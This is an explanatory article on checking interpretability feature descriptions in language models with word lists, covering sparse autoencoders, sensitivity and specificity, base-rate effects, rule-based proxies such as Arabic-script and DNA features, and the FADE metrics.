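# Testing learned features with word lists

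## Features, their descriptions and the word-list test

A word-list test checks what a small part of a neural network responds to. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models isolate thousands or millions of such parts and attach a short phrase to each, such as "mentions of coffee". The simplest way to check whether a phrase is right is to collect some words that fit it and some that do not, run them all through the model, and count how often the part becomes active on each set. The counts are harder to interpret than to collect, because they depend on how the tester chose the words, and because a concept that fills half of a test list may make up a thousandth of ordinary text.

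### Tokens, activations and features

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The cuts depend on the characters, including spaces and capital letters, not on the meaning of the words. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of single neurons in language models, gives the example of "Harvard", which is a single token after a space but is otherwise split into "Har" and "vard". The model passes the tokens through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

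Some of the numbers belong to neurons, the network's basic units, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and stores each concept as a combination of many neurons. Researchers therefore look for the combinations. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few components from a very large stock. Given the activations z of one token, it computes

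h(z) = ReLU(z·W_enc + b_enc)

ẑ = h(z)·W_dec + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and ẑ is the attempt to reproduce z. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reproduction and the second penalises activity, so that most entries of h(z) end up at zero. Each entry of h(z) is the value of one feature on that token, and the matching row of W_dec is the feature's direction in the space of activations. The full set of features that one SAE has learned is its dictionary.

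A feature is a direction or unit that takes a numerical value on each token. Neurons also fit this definition, and much of the older evidence is about them. A feature fires on a token when its value there exceeds a stated threshold, usually zero. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) give this convention for neurons in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

Most SAE features fire very rarely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, so even in the smallest SAE the average feature fired on fewer than three tokens in ten thousand.

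### How a feature gets its description

No one can inspect millions of features by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe them. They run a large body of text through the model under study and record the passages on which each feature takes its highest values, called its top-activating examples. A second language model then reads those passages and writes the description, a phrase that covers what they have in common.

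Recipes for describing features vary. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the 10 highest-activating sentences. For *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read 40 examples per feature, each with 32 tokens of context, and described 540 features for about $5; scoring the descriptions cost another $45. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 10 top examples plus five from each quartile of the feature's nonzero values, and keeps separate articles for testing. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, these choices dominate the variance in the scores that descriptions receive.

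Sampling examples below the strongest ones guards against a known problem, which is that the strongest can be unrepresentative. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron that fires on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. In ten billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were the fragment "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". A language model that saw only those 20 would probably have written a description about German words for beauty.

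Descriptions can also be wrong when the examples are representative. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked at features in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. One feature, described as "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin" because it responds to the token "coff", so the description was narrower than the feature. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, report the opposite fault. A feature for the idiom "under someone's belt" had been described as "belt", which was too loose to generate sentences that would activate it. A word list built on "belt" would fail because of the description. A failed test therefore doesn't show whether the feature is erratic or its description is poor, and the tester has to look at the misses to find out.

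### The test, step by step

The tester first turns the description into a finite list of concept words. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example "years between 2000 and 2003", for which the list might be the four strings "2000" to "2003". The tester must decide whether to include the end points, since English speakers disagree about whether "between" includes them. In their own experiment, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases per description, the top of the 5 to 20 samples that Puri and colleagues give as the typical size of a generated test set.

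The next step is to choose control words, which lie outside the concept and show how often the feature fires anyway. For the years example, Huang and colleagues suggest "pizza" and "$5.75". Words this far from the concept would not have exposed the coffee feature. A useful control list for coffee needs words with similar spellings, such as "coffin" and "coffer", and words on related topics, such as "tea" and "breakfast". Another method, which Huang and colleagues used in their experiment, is to search a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires and ask a language model which of them fall outside the description. This finds faults quickly but cannot measure how common they are, because the set contains only strings on which the neuron fires.

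The words then go into the model, either alone or inside sentences. A word on its own has no surrounding text that could activate the feature, but it also lacks the context that many features need. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found that many SAE features stopped firing on their own activating examples when only ten tokens were left on either side. Sentences are closer to normal use, and Huang and colleagues chose them. Because activations depend only on earlier text, testing a word at the start of a sentence is in effect the same as testing it alone.

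While the model runs, the tester records the feature's value on each token of the listed word and keeps the largest. This way, a word counts as a hit even if the feature fires on only one of its tokens. A feature for universities, for example, might not fire on "Har" but fire on "vard", when the name "Harvard" is complete. However, taking the maximum also makes longer words more likely to count as hits by chance. A feature that fired at random on 5% of tokens would fire somewhere in a three-token word about 14% of the time, so concept words and control words should be of similar length in tokens.

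The last choice is the threshold above which the feature counts as active. Zero is simple, but it counts the weakest activations the same as the strongest, and weak activations are the least reliable. Templeton and colleagues observed this in a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost entirely on references to the bridge, while its weak ones were also on other San Francisco landmarks. A higher threshold removes such false positives but also loses some true cases. A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can unintentionally make the feature look better than it is.

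Every word now falls into one cell of a two-by-two table: concept word or control word, fired or did not fire.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Two ratios summarise the table. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the concept present in which the feature fires. Specificity is the share of the feature's firings in which the concept is present. Suppose a feature fires on 18 of 20 listed words and 1 of 20 controls. Its sensitivity is 18/20, or 90%. Its specificity on this list is 18/19, or about 95%, because 18 of its 19 firings were on listed words.

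Statisticians call the second ratio precision. They use "specificity" for the share of concept-free cases on which a test stays negative, here 19/20. Interpretability papers usually mean precision when they say "specificity". Templeton and colleagues, for instance, call a feature specific if the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. But *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies crosscoders, a relative of the SAE that can span several layers, computes specificity in the statisticians' way. Huang and colleagues call sensitivity "precision" and the second ratio "recall", because they treat the description as a prediction about the neuron, where others treat the neuron as a detector of the concept. Because the names vary, the safest way to tell which ratio a paper reports is to check the denominator.

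A feature can do well on one ratio and badly on the other. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, and counted how many made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts. Such a feature may fire only on text about coffee but miss most of that text. Templeton and colleagues concentrated on specificity and had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept.

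### What a balanced list leaves out

The invented feature looks excellent on both measures. We can now run it on a million tokens of ordinary text, of which 1,000 are listed words, and assume that it fires at the same rates as in the test.

| | Fires | Does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed words in the test | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Control words in the test | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Listed words in a million tokens | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
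| All other tokens | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

The feature fires 50,850 times, and only 900 of those firings are on the concept. Its specificity has dropped from about 95% to under 2%, although nothing about the feature has changed. In general, if s is the sensitivity, b the share of the text that belongs to the concept (the base rate) and f the rate of firing on everything else, then

specificity = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

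In a balanced list, b is one half, but in real text it varies, and here it is one in a thousand. The statisticians' specificity does not depend on b and stays at 95%, so anyone who confuses it with the other ratio will miss the drop in that ratio.

The invented false-alarm rate of 5% is harsh, as the average SAE feature fires far less often than that on any kind of token. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, the same feature would fire about 300 times outside the concept, and its specificity would be 75%. Twenty controls are too few to tell these situations apart. One firing in 20 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, which puts the specificity in text between 0.4% and 42%. To show with the same confidence that at least half of the firings are on the concept, the tester would need about 3,300 controls without a single firing. Those controls would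 also have to be a fair sample of ordinary text rather than hand-picked words.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron that separated the titles of research papers from other tokens with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.95. However, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings. The neuron responded to a coherent category, but a broader one than the score suggested. The random non-title tokens used as controls were a poor choice because they rarely included headings.

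A balanced list is a reasonable way to measure sensitivity, at least for the words on it, because it supplies examples of a concept. Any given concept is rare in natural text, so a random sample would contain few. The list provides little evidence about specificity in real text.

### Four views and three questions

Researchers disagree about what to do next, with four main views. Some want lists defined by a checkable rule, as with Arabic script, so that a computer can mark every firing in a large text as right or wrong. Others draw the list from the description, because most concepts have no such rule and the description is the claim that needs testing. A third group prefers held-out text, which played no part in finding, selecting or describing the feature, and often scores a description by how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activations. Advocates of causal intervention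 change the feature's value inside the model and measure the effect on the output, since a feature may track a concept without the model using it.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether a feature that fires on the words responds to the concept or only to the tokens. This remains a concern because *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that inserting a few tokens into unrelated text significantly raised the activation of between 45% and 90% of candidate "reasoning" features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The second is whether the feature still fires on keyword-free text, which conveys the concept without any word that names it. The third is whether a test counts as independent when the word list and the description come from the same source, such as one language model working from one set of examples.

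## The case for lists with a checkable rule of membership

When a rule decides membership, as with Arabic script, the tester doesn't have to pick words. A program can label every token in a large body of ordinary text and compare the labels with the feature's values. The concept then appears at its natural frequency, so the tester can measure specificity rather than guess it from a few dozen controls.

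With a checkable rule, two researchers who test the same feature on the same text will get the same labels and counts. Anyone who doubts the rule can look up the tokens where the rule and the feature don't match. Labels from a language model are less reproducible because they can change with the prompt or the model version.

### Scoring text by likelihood

The historical model for these tests is a 2023 study from Anthropic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a language model that had only one layer. They studied four features closely, which responded to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, an encoding that writes binary data as letters, digits and two symbols. For each context they wrote a proxy, a formula that estimates how much more likely a string s is in that context than in the training text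 as a whole:

score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

A positive score means that the string is more typical of the context than of text in general. Bricken and colleagues used a logarithm because they expected features to track log-likelihoods, given that a feature's value affects the model's scores for the next token almost linearly.

The denominator, P(s), is estimated by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in s. The numerator depends on the context. For base64, each of the 64 permitted characters has a probability of 1/64, and any other character has a probability of one in ten billion. For DNA, the letters A, T, C and G each have a probability of 1/4.

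The two scripts need a different method, because Arabic and Hebrew are not random strings of characters. Here the proxy relies on Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number and groups the numbers into blocks by script. By Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s)·P(s) / P(Arabic). The term P(s) cancels, which leaves

score(s) = log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) )

Bricken and colleagues set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in s lies in an Arabic block, and to one in ten billion otherwise. If P(Arabic) is 0.0013, the score is about +6.6 for a string in Arabic script and −16.4 for any other, so in practice the score is a yes-or-no test. The exceptions are tokens that hold only part of a character, since the tokenizer often splits characters outside the Latin alphabet. For these, the researchers sampled real occurrences and counted how often each token belonged to the script.

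A feature's value may also build up over several tokens, so the score for a token is the highest score of any string that ends there. This caused a problem with DNA because "CAT" is a single token whose letters are all valid in DNA, so P(s | DNA) is (1/4)³, or 1/64. If "CAT" made up one in 100,000 tokens of the training text, its score would be log(100,000/64), or about 7.4, and the proxy would label the first word of "CAT scan" as DNA. Bricken and colleagues therefore scored only groups of at least two tokens. In ordinary prose, the token before "CAT" almost always contains a character other than A, T, C or G, which makes the pair's score strongly negative.

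### The Arabic feature

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired. That share rose with activation, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its value was above 5. By the specificity formula given earlier, the 81% share implies that the feature fired on at most about 3 in 10,000 tokens of other text.

The 81% figure may be slightly too low. The proxy treats characters that many scripts share, such as punctuation, as non-Arabic, so if the feature fires on a comma in an Arabic sentence, that counts as a false alarm. Many of the Hebrew feature's apparent errors at strong activations were on such characters.

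Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the proxy. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and falls both when the feature misses Arabic text and when it fires on other text. For two rare yes-or-no variables, it is roughly the square root of sensitivity times specificity. If the feature had only been on or off, a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This is a rough guide at best, because the correlation also depends on the strength of each activation.

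A fixed rule also lets researchers compare units. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small part of that mixture. In a second model, trained from a different random start, Bricken and colleagues found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first feature. Judged by the same proxy, the second feature was more specific than the first at weak activations. They also tested how the model's output changed when they switched the original feature off or pinned it at a high value.

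### Misses by the feature and misses by the rule

When the rule and the feature disagree, either can be wrong. The main Arabic feature did not fire on five random examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". These were real misses, since the prefix is in Arabic script, but another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Similarly, when the tokenizer split an Arabic character in two, the main feature fired only on the last piece and a third feature fired on the first. The dictionary as a whole covered the script, but anyone who used the main feature alone to detect Arabic would have missed these tokens.

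When the rule and the DNA feature disagreed, the rule was usually wrong. It rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space, although the feature correctly fired there. The feature also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", a common way to write the start of a sequence. The punctuation is not DNA, but the model can use it to predict that DNA will follow. Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples from several activation levels and found that the feature did indicate a DNA sequence in all but two of the disagreements, so a tester who trusted the rule would have counted correct activations as errors.

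| Context | Rule | Correlation with feature | Sources of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | Only A, T, C and G | 0.80 | Rule rejects sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | Unicode blocks | 0.74 | Other features fire on "al-" and on parts of characters |
| Hebrew script | Unicode blocks | 0.55 | Another feature fires on the first part of split characters |
| Base64 | 64 permitted characters | 0.38 | Rule also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

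The correlations therefore don't rank the features. Bricken and colleagues considered the base64 feature quite specific and attributed its low correlation mostly to an overly broad proxy. A rule makes it easy to find cases where the rule and the feature disagree, but a person still has to read them to decide which was wrong. The tester can then fix the rule, for example by allowing spaces in DNA sequences, but has to check it on new text, because a rule adjusted to fit a feature's firings will agree with them.

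### Rules about spelling

The most widely used rule today is that the words share a first letter. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded which features were active on the word itself. For each letter they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer directly from the model's activations. If the probe identifies the letter but the feature does not fire, the feature has missed information that was present in the activations. None of the SAEs matched the probes at identifying first letters.

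One feature seemed to respond to words that start with S and had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short". A second feature, specific to forms of "short", fired instead and supplied the information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and trace it to SAE training, which penalises activity. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can activate one fewer feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and keeping the general feature off for that word.

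Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. The gap at "al-" looks similar, though Bricken and colleagues did not test whether absorption caused it. Such gaps are hard to find with a short list, because 20 words that start with S could easily leave out "short". With a rule, researchers can check the whole vocabulary.

*Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the test, applying it to a new type of SAE, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of concepts. The rule determines which words belong on a list, but researchers still choose the cut-offs. *Tree SAE* uses a lenient one, counting a feature as representing a letter if its F1 score is above 0.4. Chanin and colleagues set their thresholds for absorption after inspecting the data by hand.

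### Rules about context

A rule can also describe the text around a token. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a feature involved in induction, in which a language model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "blackboard" has occurred and "black" appears again, the model predicts "board". The feature fires on that second "black", or on any other token that "board" followed earlier. Almost any token can qualify, so no list of words could capture this, but a program can easily check whether "board" followed an earlier occurrence of the same token.

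In a million tokens, the proxy found 68 cases where the pattern was present but the feature did not fire. Kissane and colleagues read all 68 and concluded that "board" was clearly not the right prediction in any of them, often because the text contained a stronger pattern that pointed to another token. Calculating the feature's sensitivity would also require the number of times the pattern occurred. At medium activations, some of the apparent false alarms were looser versions of the pattern that the proxy did not cover.

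The researchers also tested two rival explanations: that the feature fired on any repeated pattern, and that it fired whenever the model predicted "board". In random repeated text, it fired only where "board" was due next. It did not fire on a sentence about a student running her fingernails "on a chalk", where "board" is the obvious next token, but it did fire when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence.

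A single rule of this kind can be used to test many features. Kissane and colleagues picked out 586 features that depended mainly on an induction head, the part of the model that copies earlier patterns, and a control group of 500 that did not. A feature passed their automated test if it fired in at least 60% of the places where its own version of the pattern predicted it would. Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed, compared with 3 of the 500 controls.

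Code allows membership rules that depend little on how the text looks. Templeton and colleagues looked for features active in code because correctness can be defined precisely there. One feature fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on a division by zero. Another feature fired on a function's name when the function added numbers, but not when a function with the same name multiplied them. It also fired when the function only called another function that did the adding. In principle, a program could check such facts at scale by running the code, although Templeton and colleagues used only a few examples.

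### Where rules run out

Few concepts have rules like these. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked their four features for being easy to analyse, and that a simple proxy would be hard to define for most of the others, such as one for text about fantasy games. Kissane and colleagues had the same difficulty with a feature for text about pets. Their proxy marked every token after any word in a handmade set that included "dog", "pet" and "canine". A computer can apply that rule exactly, but after a single mention of a dog it would label the rest of a long article as about pets.

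A string search can fail to isolate a concept even when the concept has a one-word name. To find out how often each chemical element appeared in training text, Templeton and colleagues searched for its name with a space on each side. The search for "lead" also matched the verb.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) give a rough measure of how many features literal rules can cover. They had a language model describe features in a formal notation with three basic elements: an exact string, the forms of a word (such as "color", "colors" and "coloring"), and a semantic field (such as all colours). A program can check the first directly and the second with a dictionary, but someone has to decide what counts as a member of the third. Across 1,000 features per layer from each of three SAEs, semantic fields became more common in later layers and word forms became less common.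 Literal rules therefore probably cover a smaller share of features in later layers.

The notation makes descriptions more repeatable. Given different samples of a feature's activating text, the describing model produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that used ordinary English. Boggust and colleagues still used a language model to score the descriptions, as earlier studies had.

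### A rubric in place of a rule

Templeton and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 proxies, gave them up when they moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, because the method did not generalise to more abstract features. Instead they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to compare each feature's description with the text on which it fired and give a score from 0 to 3:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage.
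- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words near it.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

The researchers scored about 1,000 activations for each of four features. These features represented the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The judge rated all the text that strongly activated a feature as highly consistent with its description, and the scores fell as activations weakened, as they had with the Arabic proxy. The researchers checked a number of the ratings by hand. They had chosen these four features for their straightforward meanings, so the scores do not represent the whole dictionary. However, they also applied the rubric to randomly selected features and found that these were significantly more specific than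 neurons.

The main gain was that a judge could accept a wider range of matches than a word list. The transit feature fired strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, and also on wormholes. A list of transport words would have counted wormholes as an error, but a judge working from the description can recognise the connection. The scale also allows partial matches. When the bridge feature fires weakly on another San Francisco landmark, a yes-or-no rule counts that as a failure, just as it would for a recipe.

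But the test no longer has a fixed standard. With the DNA proxy, a reader can see that a space in "TGG AGT" caused a wrong label, and can correct it. A rating of 2 from Claude 3 Opus has no such explanation, and repeating the test requires the same judge and prompt. A lenient judge could also connect a broad description to almost any passage, which would make the feature seem more specific than it is.

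The rubric also covers only half of the two-by-two table, because Templeton and colleagues rated only text on which the feature had fired. A rule labels every token, including those on which the feature doesn't fire, so it can reveal misses like the gap at "al-". As a basic check on sensitivity, Templeton and colleagues confirmed that the bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Tian and colleagues later found only a weak correlation, 0.24, between a feature's interpretability score and its sensitivity.

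## The case for drawing the list from the description

Few features can be defined by a rule, as Arabic script can by its Unicode blocks, but nearly every feature has a description. Researchers who build their word lists from the description argue that it is a claim about which strings make the feature fire. If the description is "colour-related words", the feature should fire on "violet" and "magenta" but not on "bakery", and anyone can check this by running the three words through the model.

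Huang and colleagues state the claim formally. Let ⟦E⟧ be the set of all strings that fit a description E. The description is right about a neuron a, on a set of test strings Q, if for every string q in Q

a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧

The set ⟦E⟧ is infinite, since "the year before 2002" fits "years between 2000 and 2003" just as "2001" does, so the tester samples from it. It counts against the description if the neuron does not fire on a sampled string or fires on a string outside ⟦E⟧.

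Sampling from the description also brings in rare cases. A colour word that occurs once in ten million tokens has about a 10% chance of turning up in a random million tokens, but a tester can put it on the list. How much such cases matter depends on what the feature is for. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it fires on only some of them, researchers who study it will learn how the model handles those requests, but not how it handles harmful requests in general.

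### The test on GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues tested descriptions that OpenAI researchers had published in 2023. GPT-4 had described about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and then predicted each neuron's activations from its description. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these at random, so they were testing descriptions that already counted as very good.

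For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 examples and wrote a sentence containing each one. The neuron had fired on every string from the corpus search, and GPT-3.5 also judged which of those strings fit the description. The sample prompt for "color-related words" contains 20 strings, including "green", "silver", "phoenix" and "grandchildren", and GPT-3.5 accepted only the five that name colours.

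GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on descriptions about spelling, because it has no direct access to the letters inside a token. For those descriptions, Huang and colleagues used regular expressions, patterns that a program matches character by character. They also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

The neurons fired on 64% of the listed strings. This is the sensitivity, which Huang and colleagues call precision. Of all the test strings on which the neurons fired, 50% fit the description. This is the specificity, which they call recall. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions were therefore far better than chance, but even these top-scoring neurons failed to fire on about a third of the listed strings.

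The sensitivity figure is more reliable than the specificity figure, which depends on how many outside firings the corpus search supplied. If a neuron fires on 13 of its 20 listed strings, adding 13 outside firings gives a specificity of 50%, and adding 26 gives 33%.

Across the 300 neurons, the F1 score was nearly uncorrelated with GPT-4's original score (−0.1). Part of the reason may be that the original scores varied little, since all were between 0.8 and 1, and that 20 strings give only a rough estimate for any one neuron. Researchers therefore cannot use the original score to pick out the best descriptions within this top group, though it may still be informative across all 300,000 neurons.

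Huang and colleagues also used a linear probe to predict from several neurons' activations whether a string fit a description. With 16 neurons whose descriptions closely matched the concept, the F1 score rose to 0.73. But 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so the descriptions helped little in choosing neurons for the probe. When the researchers intervened on neurons to see whether the model used the concepts, the descriptions did even worse.

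The errors were often systematic. Sensitivity was 78% for descriptions of spelling or form and 62% for the rest. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". Another had the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When Huang and colleagues replaced each adjective in its test sentences with an antonym, such as "major" for "minor", the neuron fired about as strongly. They found antonym errors in at least 6 of the 100 descriptions they inspected. Controls like "pizza" would not have exposed these errors, so a list for a description of size or degree should include opposites.

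### How a high score can hide a missing year

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to explain why a description can have a high original score and still fail their test. Its description is "year 2000 and 2001", but it fires only on "2000". GPT-4's score used ten passages, of which five were the neuron's strongest examples and five were random. The strongest examples all contain "2000", so "2001" can only appear in the random ones. If a share p of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

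1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the ten passages contradicts the description is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the description can receive a perfect score. In a list drawn from the description, half of the strings contain "2001", so the neuron's sensitivity is 50% and the error is obvious.

The example depends on the list including both years. A tester who wrote 20 sentences about 2000 would also have missed the error.

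### Weak descriptions and weak features

Later researchers applied the same idea to SAE features, where failures are harder to interpret. If a neuron fails on a list, the description is wrong, because the neuron is part of the model. An SAE feature is a learned approximation, and Tian and colleagues point out that its failure can mean either that the description is inaccurate or that the feature misses cases it should cover.

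In early trials, researchers added the feature's description to the prompt that asked for texts like its activating examples. This made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general, so they dropped the descriptions. Some texts still didn't activate their features. The researchers showed human judges 62 of these texts alongside real activating examples. The judges rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. So in most of these cases, the text was a fair test and the feature was at fault. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE.

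Other evidence suggests that descriptions cause a large share of the failures. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several descriptions of the same features, in two layers of each of three open models. It measured generative accuracy, which is how reliably texts written from a description activate the feature. The default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, came from the small model GPT-4o-mini and scored between 16% and 38%, depending on the model and layer. Descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher in all six layers, with a range of 19% to 56%. Since the features were the same, the difference must come from the descriptions.

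He and colleagues then used the test to train a model that writes descriptions. The model proposed several descriptions for a feature, and a second language model wrote texts from each one. Each description's score was the feature's highest activation on any of the texts written from it, and they trained the model to prefer higher-scoring descriptions. After two rounds, generative accuracy was between 27% and 58%, the best result in every layer.

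Part of that gain may come from narrower descriptions. Boggust and colleagues note that tests based on generated text favour descriptions that are slightly too narrow, while tests that match a description to known activating text favour slightly broad ones. One description from the trained model is about the Dart programming language and names specific files and classes. The test sentence written from it contained so many of these names that the feature's activation reached 135.5, above its previous recorded maximum of 80.6. Neuronpedia's description of the same feature, "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", led to a sentence about HTML that did not activate the feature at all. The Dart description is clearly more useful, but the result doesn't show whether the feature also activates on other kinds of code. A feature can activate on every item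 in a narrow list and also on a much wider range of text than its description covers.

### Separating the faults with FADE

Puri and colleagues designed FADE, which has four measures, to distinguish these faults. They argue that short lists tied to particular tokens or rigid sentence patterns are poorly suited to abstract concepts, and they combine generated text with natural text.

Clarity is the closest to a word-list test. A language model writes texts that express the description, and the tester compares the feature's values on them with its values on random passages from a large corpus. The controls are natural text because a model that has to write without mentioning a concept may produce something odd. Let p be the share of pairs, each with one written text and one random passage, in which the written text has the higher value. Then

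clarity = |2p − 1|

A clarity of 0 means the feature does not separate the two groups, and 1 means it separates them completely. The tester doesn't have to choose a threshold, and because clarity uses an absolute value, neurons that represent a concept with low values instead of high ones can also score well.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text only. The tester samples passages at different activation levels, and a language model rates the concept in each as absent, partly present or clearly present. The tester discards the passages rated partly present, since that rating is the least reliable. When Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o, the two models agreed on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated absent and 79% of those it rated clearly present, but only 45% of those it rated partly present.

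Purity uses the same ratings to check whether high activations occur only on the concept. It averages specificity over every possible threshold:

purity = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1})·p_j

where r_j is the sensitivity and p_j the specificity at threshold j. The fourth measure, faithfulness, is a causal one and records whether changing the feature's value makes the model write about the concept.

Comparing the measures helps locate a fault. The feature for "under someone's belt" was loosely described as "belt". Its clarity was low, but its responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages that activated it did contain the word. Another feature fired strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words. Its clarity and purity were both low, which suggests it has several meanings.

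Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 random neurons from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 1,000 features from SAEs trained on the same layer. For the SAE features, they compared their own descriptions with Neuronpedia's.

| Unit | Source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
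| SAE, 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

SAE features had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity, so they were more specific but harder to describe precisely enough to trigger. The larger dictionary did worse on all three measures with every set of descriptions. The researchers suggest that it divides concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words. For the smaller dictionary, new descriptions raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.57, a bigger change than the gap between neurons and SAE features. A tester who relied only on generated text could therefore have blamed the SAE for a fault in the descriptions.

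### Fetching images by keyword

Vision researchers run a similar test with images, using a search engine in place of a language model. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways, and studied the 64 neurons in one of its last layers. For each neuron, a reasoning program searched about two million Wikipedia categories for the label that best separated images with high activations from images with low ones.

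To test a label, Dalal and colleagues entered it into Google Images and collected up to 200 new pictures. They compared how often the neuron fired on these target images and on images fetched for other labels. In the table below, coverage is the share of the original images that the label sorted correctly.

| Label | Coverage | Fired on target images | Fired on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 99.4% | 88.7% | 28.9% |
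| Mountain and bushes | 99.5% | 87.0% | 25.0% |
| Building | 99.7% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Central reservation | 98.6% | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 99.9% | 16.0% | 39.1% |

Every label had coverage above 96%, but target rates on new images ranged from 4% to 100%. The best label for the original images could therefore be nearly useless on new ones, which is a strong reason to test a description on new examples.

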